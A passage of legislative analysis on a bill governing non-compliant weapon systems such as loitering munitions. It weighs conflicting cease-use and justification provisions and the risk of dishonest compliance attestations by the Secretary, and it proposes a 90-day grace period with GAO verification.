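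These two instructions conflict, since a weapon that nobody is using needs no justification for continued use. A Pentagon lawyer would argue that the second implies permission to keep using the weapon, because otherwise it would have no purpose. A lawyer for Congress would answer that "immediately cease" is a plain order, and that the justification only helps Congress decide whether to change the law. Section 9 supports the Pentagon's reading, because it requires a twice-yearly report on every non-compliant system in the field, with reasons for keeping it there. Section 9 might still be consistent with a ban, since troops can have a weapon without using it, but section 11 refers expressly to use. A court may never settle the question, because few people could show the direct injury needed to sue.

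The timing is also awkward, because the first report under section 9 is due six months before the Secretary has to finish reviewing the weapons in use.

A strict ban could make the attestations less honest. Suppose a loitering munition keeps good records but omits the operator's name. During a war, the Secretary would have to withdraw it at once or attest that it complies. Most Secretaries would find a way to attest, and the act requires nobody else to check. A less strict rule would probably remove more bad systems from service.

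Schiff could replace the conflicting instructions with a short grace period. The Secretary could keep a non-compliant weapon in use for 90 days, renewable once, by naming the missing requirement and a temporary safeguard, such as a second person who writes down each decision. After 180 days, the Pentagon would have to stop using the weapon and would have no money to operate it until GAO confirmed that the fault was fixed.
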